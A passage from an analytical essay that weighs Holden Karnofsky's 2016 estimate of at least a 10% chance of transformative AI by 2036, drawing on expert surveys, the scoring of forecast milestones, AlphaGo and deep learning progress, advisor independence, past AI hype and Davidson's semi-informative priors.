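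The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 12 years closer. AI Impacts kept the questions mostly identical but, according to its *FAQ*, invited people from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, which seems likely to have mattered more.

The wording of the question has an even larger effect than the year. As well as asking about HLMI, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 respondents put the 50% date for all occupations at 2138, 77 years later than for all tasks. Yet the two questions sound almost equivalent, and the one about occupations is if anything easier, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Portfolio reports that in the latest survey the date for occupations was 2098, still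 56 years later than for all tasks, and the survey team couldn't fully explain the gap.

A smaller change in wording also shifts the answers. In 2016, people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for its probability in 40 years gave a median of 30%. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, found a similar gap for some narrower tasks. When asked for a year, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song within ten years, but when asked for the probability at ten years, they gave 27.5%.

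The choice of wording could determine whether the survey supports Karnofsky's claim. If, as a simplification, HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, then a 50% chance by 2061 implies a chance of about 27% by 2036, while a 50% chance by 2138 implies only about 11%. Both exceed the claim's 10% minimum, but assuming a constant yearly chance favors early arrival. Anyone who thinks researchers need decades of groundwork first would give a lower chance by 2036, which could easily fall below 10% with the later date.

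These are also probabilities of AI doing everything, and Karnofsky's event requires much less. Looser definitions can produce very different answers. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample was too small to be strong evidence. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the framing of questions and the choice of respondents among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Karnofsky had also complained about the respondents in 2016.

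### How accurate were the 2016 respondents?

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at poker. The answers can be used to check whether the people forecasting HLMI were good at forecasting AI in general.

Levermore did this in early 2023. He judged that the respondents had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

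The respondents scored 0.19. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times longer, or to come 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27, so they got the overall pace roughly right. They did less well at telling which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21.

Levermore had to make several rough judgements. He rounded most of the probabilities down, and he thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also warned that skill at forecasting song-writing or poker over six years may not carry over to forecasting human-level AI over several decades.

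Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the same milestones separately and found that the 2016 respondents had guessed too early on six and too late on six. He thought this was astonishingly good until he looked at the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group answered the same questions. Nine milestones came sooner than that group expected, and none came later. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

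Alexander suspected that respondents in both years had mostly chosen a number of years that sounded reasonable: a few for something easy, five or ten for something harder, and about fifty for something very hard. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. If he was right, the 2016 respondents may have done well partly because the numbers that sounded reasonable happened to be correct.

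This is a serious problem for the poll that Karnofsky used. Müller and Bostrom had noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked. The most cited researchers in their poll put a 10% chance of HLMI eleven years away. If researchers say eleven years whenever they mean "possible but unlikely", they might have given the same answer in 1993 or 2003, and it tells us little about 2036. The HLMI dates in later surveys don't follow this pattern, since the wait for a 50% chance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. But most of that change came after 2022, when researchers had seen what the new systems could do, and Karnofsky made his estimate before any of those systems existed.

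## What did deep learning, AlphaGo and private talks with researchers add?

Karnofsky put much more weight on a separate argument about how AI research makes progress. Nobody knew whether transformative AI would take many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Deep learning had recently done well on a wide range of tasks, which suggested that a few general insights might be enough. Karnofsky therefore saw a "live possibility" that deep learning would be sufficient, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning. A small group of researchers he trusted had also tried to list the remaining obstacles, and had found none that would clearly take decades to overcome.

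### A few insights or many

Karnofsky distinguished between what a mind does and how it does it. He called activities such as studying physics and writing a memo intellectual functions. To carry them out, a brain or computer performs mechanical operations, which he called underlying algorithms, on raw data. He wanted to know how many different algorithms all the functions require.

Many of the people he spoke to seemed to assume that intellectual work requires many different algorithms. On this view, a machine scientist would need one kind of algorithm for reading papers, another for spotting important questions, and others for designing experiments, handling equipment and writing up the results. Researchers would have to invent each one separately, and inventing one would help little with the others. People who hold this view also tend to see the brain as extremely complex and varied.

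Others suspect that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, with minor changes, to produce abilities that look very different. If so, finding one of these algorithms could lead to progress on many abilities at once.

Karnofsky thought that what people knew about the brain and AI in 2016 was compatible with both views and a range of views in between. He believed that much of AI's earlier progress had come from fairly specialised methods, as the first view would predict.

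A simple calculation, which is not Karnofsky's, shows how much depends on the answer. It assumes that general breakthroughs happen at random but at a steady average rate. The table gives the chance that enough of them happen within 20 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | One per decade on average | One per 20 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.4% |
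| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Someone might think there is only a one in three chance that three breakthroughs would be enough for transformative AI, and otherwise expect it to need far too many to arrive by 2036. If breakthroughs come once a decade, her probability of transformative AI by then is a third of 32%, or about 11%. She can accept Karnofsky's claim while thinking he is probably wrong about how AI research works. If breakthroughs come only once every 20 years, her probability falls to a third of 8%, or about 3%, which is above Karnofsky's lower floor of 1% but well below 10%.

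It is hard to say which rate is more realistic. Karnofsky used deep learning as his standard for a breakthrough, and few ideas in AI's history have been as widely useful, so even one breakthrough per decade may be too many to expect. But AI was attracting far more people and money than before, which might bring breakthroughs sooner. The table also leaves out the time needed to build on a breakthrough. If the third one came in 2035, researchers would have about a year to turn it into transformative AI before the twenty years ended.

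### What deep learning had achieved by 2016

Karnofsky's evidence for general methods was a list of recent results compiled by his colleague Daniel Dewey. Dewey chose results that Open Philanthropy's technical advisors thought had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. He left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show Jeopardy!, which might seem significant to outsiders but did not meet that standard.

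One of the largest gains was in image recognition. In the main task of the ImageNet challenge, a program tries to label a photograph, and it makes a "top-5 error" if the correct label isn't among its five best guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Most of the drop came from 2012 onward. That year, a team using deep neural networks cut the rate by 9.4 percentage points, when a typical yearly improvement was closer to three.

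A footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the post warns that the programs behind these numbers did badly on images very unlike ImageNet's photographs, such as random noise. It would therefore be wrong to call them human-level at recognising images in general.

Speech recognition improved in a similar way. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, an older statistical method had an error rate of about 24% in 2011. Deep neural networks reduced this to about 16% the same year and about 8% by 2015. The 2011 drop is more informative for Karnofsky's argument because it came from changing the method, whereas the later improvement could be due more to extra data and faster computers.

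Another system on the list, Deep Speech 2, beat trained humans on three of four transcription tasks and narrowly lost on the fourth. Dario Amodei, one of its authors, was also one of the advisors whose impressions Dewey had used to choose the list, so the result, though real, was not evidence from outside the group.

The Atari result came closer to testing whether one method could learn many skills. Google's DeepMind used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict how many points each possible action will eventually bring. The system reached human-like scores on many games, and its designers only had to adjust it for each game's number of possible actions and, if the screen showed it, the number of lives left.

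However, although DeepMind used the same general method for every game, it trained a fresh copy of the system for each one, so a copy that had learned Pong had not learned Space Invaders. According to the post's footnotes, a single copy that could play every game would be "an extremely impressive result".

Researchers were also trying deep learning on translation, image captioning, image generation and answering questions about a text. It rarely matched people at these tasks, but Karnofsky took the attempts as a sign that it might be broadly useful. He thought researchers were still very far from having explored all its possible uses.

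Deep learning's successes gave some support to the second view of how many insights AI needs. Vision and speech researchers had largely relied on different, hand-designed techniques, and one approach had now overtaken both. But someone who believed AI needs many specialised insights could reply that the successful programs all learned from large numbers of labelled examples or from a score that measured their performance. Nobody has millions of labelled examples of good research programmes. Karnofsky himself understood that researchers had struggled to integrate logical and symbolic reasoning into deep learning. Dewey's list also covered only successes, and there was no matching list of failed attempts.

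### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was probably the best-known of several examples on the list, but Karnofsky said it was debatable whether its performance should have surprised anyone.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, so a computer can't check every way the game might continue. Until 2015, no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

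AlphaGo used two neural networks to make the problem manageable. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforcing the choices that led to wins. This self-play also provided the training data for the value network, which estimates who is likely to win from a given position.

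During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The search followed one line of play for a while, then scored the position it had reached by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played from there to the end. AlphaGo repeated this many times, kept an average score for each move it was considering, and then played the move it had explored most often.

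To choose which move to try next, the search added a bonus to each move's average winning chance. In simplified form, the bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the bonus equals P/(1 + N), and the search has tried move A 99 times, with an average winning chance of 52%. If the policy network gave A a probability of 50%, A's total is 0.52 + 0.50/100 = 0.525. The policy network gave move B only 10%, and the search has tried it once, with a winning chance of 50%. B's total is 0.50 + 0.10/2 = 0.55, so the search tries B next. The policy network has the most influence at the beginning, and the search results matter more as they accumulate.

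Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AlphaGo's policy network to the intuition of skilled players, who often just see where a good move would be and then work through the alternatives. He thought earlier programs could work through alternatives but lacked the intuition.

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. Karnofsky's figure of 8 wins out of 10 includes five informal games. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in Seoul. Karnofsky published his claim less than two months later.

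He gave two reasons for doubting that the victory was a major leap: DeepMind had invested a great deal in the project and had used a lot of hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. If a program wins because its developers spent more than anyone had before, the victory may reflect their budget more than their method. The main ingredients weren't new either. Go programs had used tree search for years. Facebook's Darkforest also combined it with a neural network, but it was only about as strong as established programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone.

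Go is also unusually well suited to computers. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Karnofsky had learned from his advisors that a system has no major difficulty producing creative ideas if it has a strong model of its problem and can evaluate possible solutions. AlphaGo had both advantages. A system trying to cure a disease may lack them, and it can't test a drug by simulating a million patients unless someone has already built a very good simulation.

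### The list of core open problems

Karnofsky relied most on an exercise that outsiders couldn't see. Over several months, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt worked on a document about what they called "core open problems" in AI, which were kinds of reasoning that seemed important and that people could do but researchers hadn't reproduced in machines. The three also discussed lines of research that might conceivably solve these problems. Open Philanthropy then invited them to its offices with three other early-career researchers from universities and companies, and all six refined the document together.

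Karnofsky reported their conclusions in general terms. The number of problems was not clearly very large, and many might have overlapping solutions. Researchers might solve many of them by extending and improving deep learning. None would clearly require many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further direct study of the human brain. He contrasted this with producing meat from stem cells, where he could identify several difficult steps and knew that slow experiments and regulators would cause delays.

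He allowed that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might be very hard and cause a dramatic slowdown in the near future, though he saw no reason to be confident of that. He also considered it "highly possible" that there were many core problems the group hadn't thought of.

The exercise was good evidence that the six researchers knew of no reason why transformative AI must take more than 20 years, but weaker evidence that no such reason existed. They may have found few obstacles because there were few, or because others would become visible only when someone tried to build the system. People designing a flying machine in 1890 could have listed lift, power and control as problems without knowing about the metal fatigue that would later bring down jet airliners.

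Taken together, the views of the people working on the document implied a probability of 10% or more, the same as Karnofsky's figure. He didn't explain how he had combined their views or how much they differed. An average of 10% could mean that all six said 10%, or that one said 50% and the other five each said 2%. In the second case, most of the group would have disagreed with the claim, and a reader would want to know why one person's estimate was so much higher.

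Karnofsky said he would have given a much lower probability if the list of problems had been longer and more diverse, or if the researchers had come to a different overall figure. But outsiders couldn't read the document, so they couldn't check whether the list was really short, whether the problems were well chosen, or whether the proposed research made sense.

He hoped the six would publish it and start a wider discussion, but left the decision to them. They don't appear to have published it. Readers may confuse it with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three co-authors released in June 2016. That paper is about preventing accidents with AI systems and doesn't estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

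### How independent were the advisors?

The obvious objection is that Karnofsky consulted Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford. By Karnofsky's own account, they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers, so relying on them too heavily was risky.

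They had also been discussing AI risk for some time. According to Coefficient Giving's older report on the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky in 2013 for a meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI for years.

*OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's page about a $30 million grant to the company where Amodei then worked, disclosed that Amodei and Karnofsky lived in the same house and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Transformer's article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky and Daniela have since married and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which both Amodeis co-founded. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

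Karnofsky replied that he shouldn't discard what he had learned just because it came from friends. He considered all three to be at the cutting edge of their field, and the friendships had let him join many long, detailed technical discussions. Other researchers might have been having similar conversations that he couldn't hear. He thought it might take years to get a diverse group of leading researchers to do the same work, if they agreed at all, because it was slow, speculative and unlikely to help their careers.

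His earlier experience with AI risk had also made him less inclined to defer to eminent people. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an Open Philanthropy essay from later in 2016, he explained that in 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support for MIRI's concerns as a sign that the experts had strong counterarguments. When he got to know more people in machine learning, he came to believe that most of their colleagues had hardly considered the subject. He concluded that someone who has thought hard about an unusual question may be a better guide to it than someone with a distinguished career in a neighbouring field. That is reasonable when the distinguished people haven't thought about the question, but it can also make it too easy to dismiss them.

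Karnofsky also looked for critics. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't already know well, and had held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most seemed generally supportive, and Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. However, a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky still listed among his reservations that he might be in an "echo chamber".

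The private conversations with researchers were a weaker test of the 10% figure than their number suggests. They were often short, they covered Open Philanthropy's plans and the risks of AI as well as timelines, and most of the researchers had spent little time thinking about risk. Karnofsky concluded that he "saw few signs that our take is clearly unreasonable", but a researcher who privately thought the right figure was 3% might still not have called 10% clearly unreasonable.

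The six people working on the document were not independent sources of evidence either, because they had read each other's arguments and several probably had similar training and expectations. If the errors in each pair of estimates have a correlation of r, averaging n equally good estimates is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With six people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Adding more friends of friends would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of estimates with that correlation would be worth only two independent ones.

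None of this shows that the estimate was too high. Deep learning researchers might have overrated their own field, but they were also well placed to notice that it was progressing quickly. The objection is that an outsider had no way to tell which effect was stronger.

The basis of the claim was much the same a year later. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the funder's work, Dewey (2017) again gave a probability of more than 10%, based on conversations with many AI researchers. He said "by 2036" instead of "within 20 years" so that the deadline would stay the same whenever someone repeated the claim.

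### Did a few general methods carry progress after 2016?

AlphaGo's successors soon provided more evidence for general methods. In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, without any human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, and MuZero later learned to play without being given the rules. At each step DeepMind removed some knowledge of Go that people had supplied. But all of these programs learned in environments with a clear score.

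The larger change came from work on language. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design for translation that relies on attention, a mechanism for calculating how relevant the parts of an input are to each other. Attention was already among the new ideas on Dewey's 2016 list, but earlier systems had added it to other designs. Researchers later used transformers for computer code, images, speech and the structure of proteins.

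Transformers also helped researchers get around the obstacle Karnofsky had singled out. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. This didn't solve every form of unsupervised learning, but it made much of the written internet usable as training material. Researchers then found that such models improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and computation. This approach, usually called scaling, allowed several years of progress without another idea as important as the transformer.

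Developers later used reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward that AlphaGo used in self-play, to train language models in two ways. In the first, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. In his 2017 talk, Dewey described early joint work on this method by OpenAI and DeepMind as promising research on making AI do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into usable assistants. In the second, which became prominent in 2024, developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming and reward it when a checker confirms the answer. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, try several approaches and correct its mistakes. Like AlphaGo, it first learns to imitate people and then practises on problems with a clear result.

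This history supports the view that a few general methods can solve many different kinds of problems. By 2026 one language model could translate, write software, answer medical questions and solve difficult mathematics problems. That made it more general than the 2015 Atari system, which used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. Karnofsky's advisors also seem to have been right that extensions of deep learning would solve many of the problems they had in mind, though this is hard to judge without seeing their list.

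It is less clear whether Karnofsky's prediction of one to three breakthroughs came true. The transformer, training on unlabelled text and reinforcement learning for reasoning could count as three. But they are all ways of using deep learning, so one could also argue that none is as general as deep learning and count zero. His wording allows both counts, so almost any decade of good progress would have fitted it.

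Developers may need few algorithms, but they still specialise by collecting expert data and building practice problems for particular fields, such as software engineering or law. If every new kind of work requires its own data and its own way of checking answers, progress could be slow and uneven even though the learning method is the same. The people Karnofsky disagreed with in 2016 would then have been wrong about the algorithms but partly right about the amount of work.

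Some researchers think current methods will not be enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and can't plan reliably because it can't predict what its actions will cause. He proposes systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will develop, without trying to predict every pixel. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks deep learning needs to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. He points out that AlphaGo was itself a hybrid, since its designers built in the tree search rather than having the networks learn it.

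Advances in mathematics and programming count against the strongest forms of these objections, because they show that systems built on language models can solve problems that take many steps of reasoning. They are much weaker evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world. In mathematics and programming, a computer can easily check the answer and a wrong attempt breaks nothing, but neither is true for a robot repairing a boiler in an unfamiliar house.

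LeCun thinks deep learning is missing something general, rather than hundreds of specialised algorithms. That is close to what Karnofsky expected when he allowed for one to three more breakthroughs, so the two disagree less than it may appear. If exactly one breakthrough is still missing at the end of 2026, then on the assumptions behind the earlier table, the chance that it arrives by May 2036 is about 61% if breakthroughs come once a decade, and about 38% if they come once every 20 years. Researchers would still need time to build on it, so in some of those cases it would arrive too late to produce transformative AI by 2036. But a person could agree with LeCun about language models and still give transformative AI more than a 10% chance by that date.

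## Should failed AI predictions and low base rates have pushed the figure below ten percent?

A sceptic could reject Karnofsky's figure without disputing anything he believed about deep learning. AI researchers had predicted human-level machines before and had been badly wrong. Revolutions as large as industrialisation are extremely rare. And a probability that nobody can calculate may be no better than a guess. Karnofsky replied to all three points in the 2016 post. Five years later, his colleague Tom Davidson estimated in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* what someone should expect if they knew almost nothing about AI except how long and how hard people had tried to build it.

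### Past false alarms

Karnofsky's reply about false alarms relied on a second review by Muehlhauser, who read several histories of AI and looked up many old predictions in their original sources. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

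Some of the most famous predictions were less extreme than they sound. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months without instructions if given the right equipment.

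The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, near the end of the peak, and covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Even then, more of them expected to wait over 50 years than under 20.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. Investment boomed again in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thought the boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. A collection of published forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the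 boom, to warn one another about inflated expectations.

Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one period of serious over-optimism, but little sign of another since. He thought it sensible to discount researchers' forecasts somewhat, because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but he saw little reason in the history to discount them further.

The early failures also count more heavily against confident predictions than against Karnofsky's. He allowed up to a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in time. Someone who gave it a 10% chance in each of the three 20-year periods between 1956 and 2016 would have put the chance of no success in any of them at 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Those 60 years without success therefore can't show that 10% was too high.

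More worryingly, Karnofsky's method might have misled him in 1960. Some early researchers thought a few general principles explained all intelligent behaviour, and that they could discover these principles by studying chess. Many also expected to understand human thinking within years. A funder who asked the brightest young researchers of the time about the remaining obstacles might have heard a short list and a high probability, much as Karnofsky did in 2016. He admitted there was a substantial chance his organisation would have believed the over-aggressive forecasts of that period.

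Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have reacted at the time. The best early criticism he found was a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that the report would have persuaded him, but he wasn't confident. He might have ignored a philosopher criticising prestigious computer scientists, or assumed that the experts had an answer he couldn't follow.

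### The burden of proof

Karnofsky accepted that such a dramatic claim should face a fairly high burden of proof, but not an overwhelming one. The agricultural revolution had happened within the past 10,000 years and the industrial revolution within the past 300. Each had sped up innovation and growth, which arguably made further revolutions more likely. He had also met very few people who thought transformative AI was highly unlikely within the next few centuries.

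The rate of past revolutions doesn't support a figure close to 10%. Two revolutions in 10,000 years implies a chance of about 0.4% in any 20-year period, which is below Karnofsky's lower floor of 1%. Counting only the past 300 years gives one revolution and a chance of about 7%, but only because that period starts shortly before the revolution. His reply therefore depends on the idea that faster innovation makes revolutions more frequent.

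Davidson later tried to quantify that idea. He assumed that there had been two revolutions of this kind, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to the technological progress made that year. Much more progress happens in a modern year than in an ancient one, so the modern chance is higher, at about 1 in 130 per year, or roughly 14% over 20 years. But these figures cover every kind of technological revolution, so Davidson used 1 in 130 as an upper limit for AI.

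Karnofsky returned to the burden of proof in 2021. By then he was forecasting PASTA, AI that automates scientific and technological research. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he discussed an objection based on economic growth. The world economy had grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and PASTA might raise that to 100% or more. The objection was that if so large a change were close, growth should already have been speeding up, but it was stagnating in the most developed economies.

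He thought this was reasonable, and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. His main answer was that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history, and that the last two centuries of steady growth may be a temporary pause. One projection of the longer trend leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely this century, but it gives weaker support to the 10% claim, because even the earliest of those dates is seven years after the claim's 2036 deadline.

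### Was ten percent just a guess?

Karnofsky distinguished his probability from the numbers people sometimes choose because they have no idea and don't want to seem overconfident. He thought his came from a substantial investigation that could have given a lower answer, so he didn't regard his argument as a case of Pascal's mugging.

He also wanted to show that he didn't give 10% to every futuristic-sounding technology. He gave a chance of 5% or less to competitive stem-cell meat, and also to a pill or protein that would work against a broad range of cancers about as well as Gleevec, a drug that works extremely well against a few.

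These examples show that Karnofsky drew distinctions, but not that the distinctions were accurate, because he supplied both sets of numbers himself. Waiting until 2036 won't settle their accuracy either, because probably neither technology will appear whether each has a 5% or a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that neither appears is about 90% in the first case and 81% in the second.

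As a further check, Karnofsky compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, such as far better control over human biology, very cheap clean energy and atomically precise manufacturing. With a few exceptions, such as pandemics, he didn't think these were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. He thought AI stood out because it was progressing quickly, a small number of further breakthroughs could plausibly be enough to make it transformative, and nobody could name a clear obstacle to this.

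The last step of his argument is harder to defend. He wrote that a figure below 10% "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time", and concluded that it was appropriate to act as though the chance was at least 10%. But he had just said that there was no solid basis for estimating the probability at all, so a figure of 12% had no solid justification either.

Evidence that fits 10% may fit 4% equally well. Suppose a geologist knows that 3% of hills in a region contain copper, and she surveys one of them and finds nothing to rule copper out. She can't conclude that the chance is at least 10% just because the survey gave her no reason to go below 10%, since the base rate gave her a good reason to start at 3%.

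The survey should still raise her estimate if it could have ruled copper out. Suppose it never rules out copper on a hill that has some, but rules it out on half of the hills that have none. Out of 1,000 hills, the survey would leave 30 that have copper and 485 of the 970 that don't. The chance of copper on one of these remaining hills is 30 out of 515, or about 6%. Karnofsky's investigation could have raised his probability in the same way, but he needed a starting probability, and the 2016 post doesn't give one.

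### What the record of long-range forecasts shows

If people had a good record of forecasting 20 years ahead, it might show how far to trust a careful judgement like Karnofsky's. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge right or wrong. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have progressed from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Having half of one's predictions come true is an excellent result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure of them, but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

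Researchers usually had no simple baseline, such as extending an existing trend, to compare the forecasts with, so they couldn't tell whether a successful forecaster was skilful or had chosen easy questions. Often nobody had planned to check whether the forecasts came true, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

Muehlhauser thought the most useful research was by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Tetlock had asked experts to forecast political and economic outcomes up to 25 years ahead, but most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score by the time he published in 2005 covered only three to five years. Their accuracy was closer to chance than that of the short-term forecasts, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead.

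Research has shown neither that 20-year forecasts are worthless nor that careful ones are reliable, so it gives no grounds for dismissing Karnofsky's figure or for trusting it. His forecast avoided some common faults because it had a deadline, a probability and a fairly detailed definition of transformative AI. But a single forecast can't show whether the events he rates at 10% happen about a tenth of the time.

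### Starting from the years of failure

Davidson tried to supply the missing starting point. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), but nothing else about what AI can do. Davidson asked what chance she should give AGI by the end of 2036, a year he chose partly so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's.

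He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of past sunrises alone. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failed trials, the next one has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81, or about 80%, leaving about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

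But the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Nobody should have been that optimistic in 1956, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, which is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. In the version he used most, the person starts out as though she had already seen one success in 1/p imaginary trials. After n real failures, her chance for the next year is 1/(n + 1/p). When she multiplies together the chances of failing in each of the next m years, most of the terms cancel, and her chance of at least one success is

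m / (n + m + 1/p − 1).

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300. From 2020, with n = 64 and m = 16, this gives a chance of 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his report. From 2016, when Karnofsky made his claim, n = 60 and m = 20 give 20/379, or 5.3%. The table also shows how long someone in 1956 would have expected to wait for an even chance of AGI.

| First-trial probability | Wait for an even chance, from 1956 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2016 |
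|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 0.6% |

To reach 10% in 2016, a person needed a first-trial probability of at least 1/121, which meant believing in 1956 that AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2076. Karnofsky's lower floor of 1% requires only a first-trial probability above about 1/1,900.

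The years of failure alone lower the estimate surprisingly little. Someone who starts with a chance of 1/300 per year and sees 64 years of failure moves only to 1/364, because she already expected the project to take centuries. Davidson concluded that anyone who uses this method and puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% does so mainly because she expected AGI to be very hard from the beginning.

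### Choosing the first-trial probability

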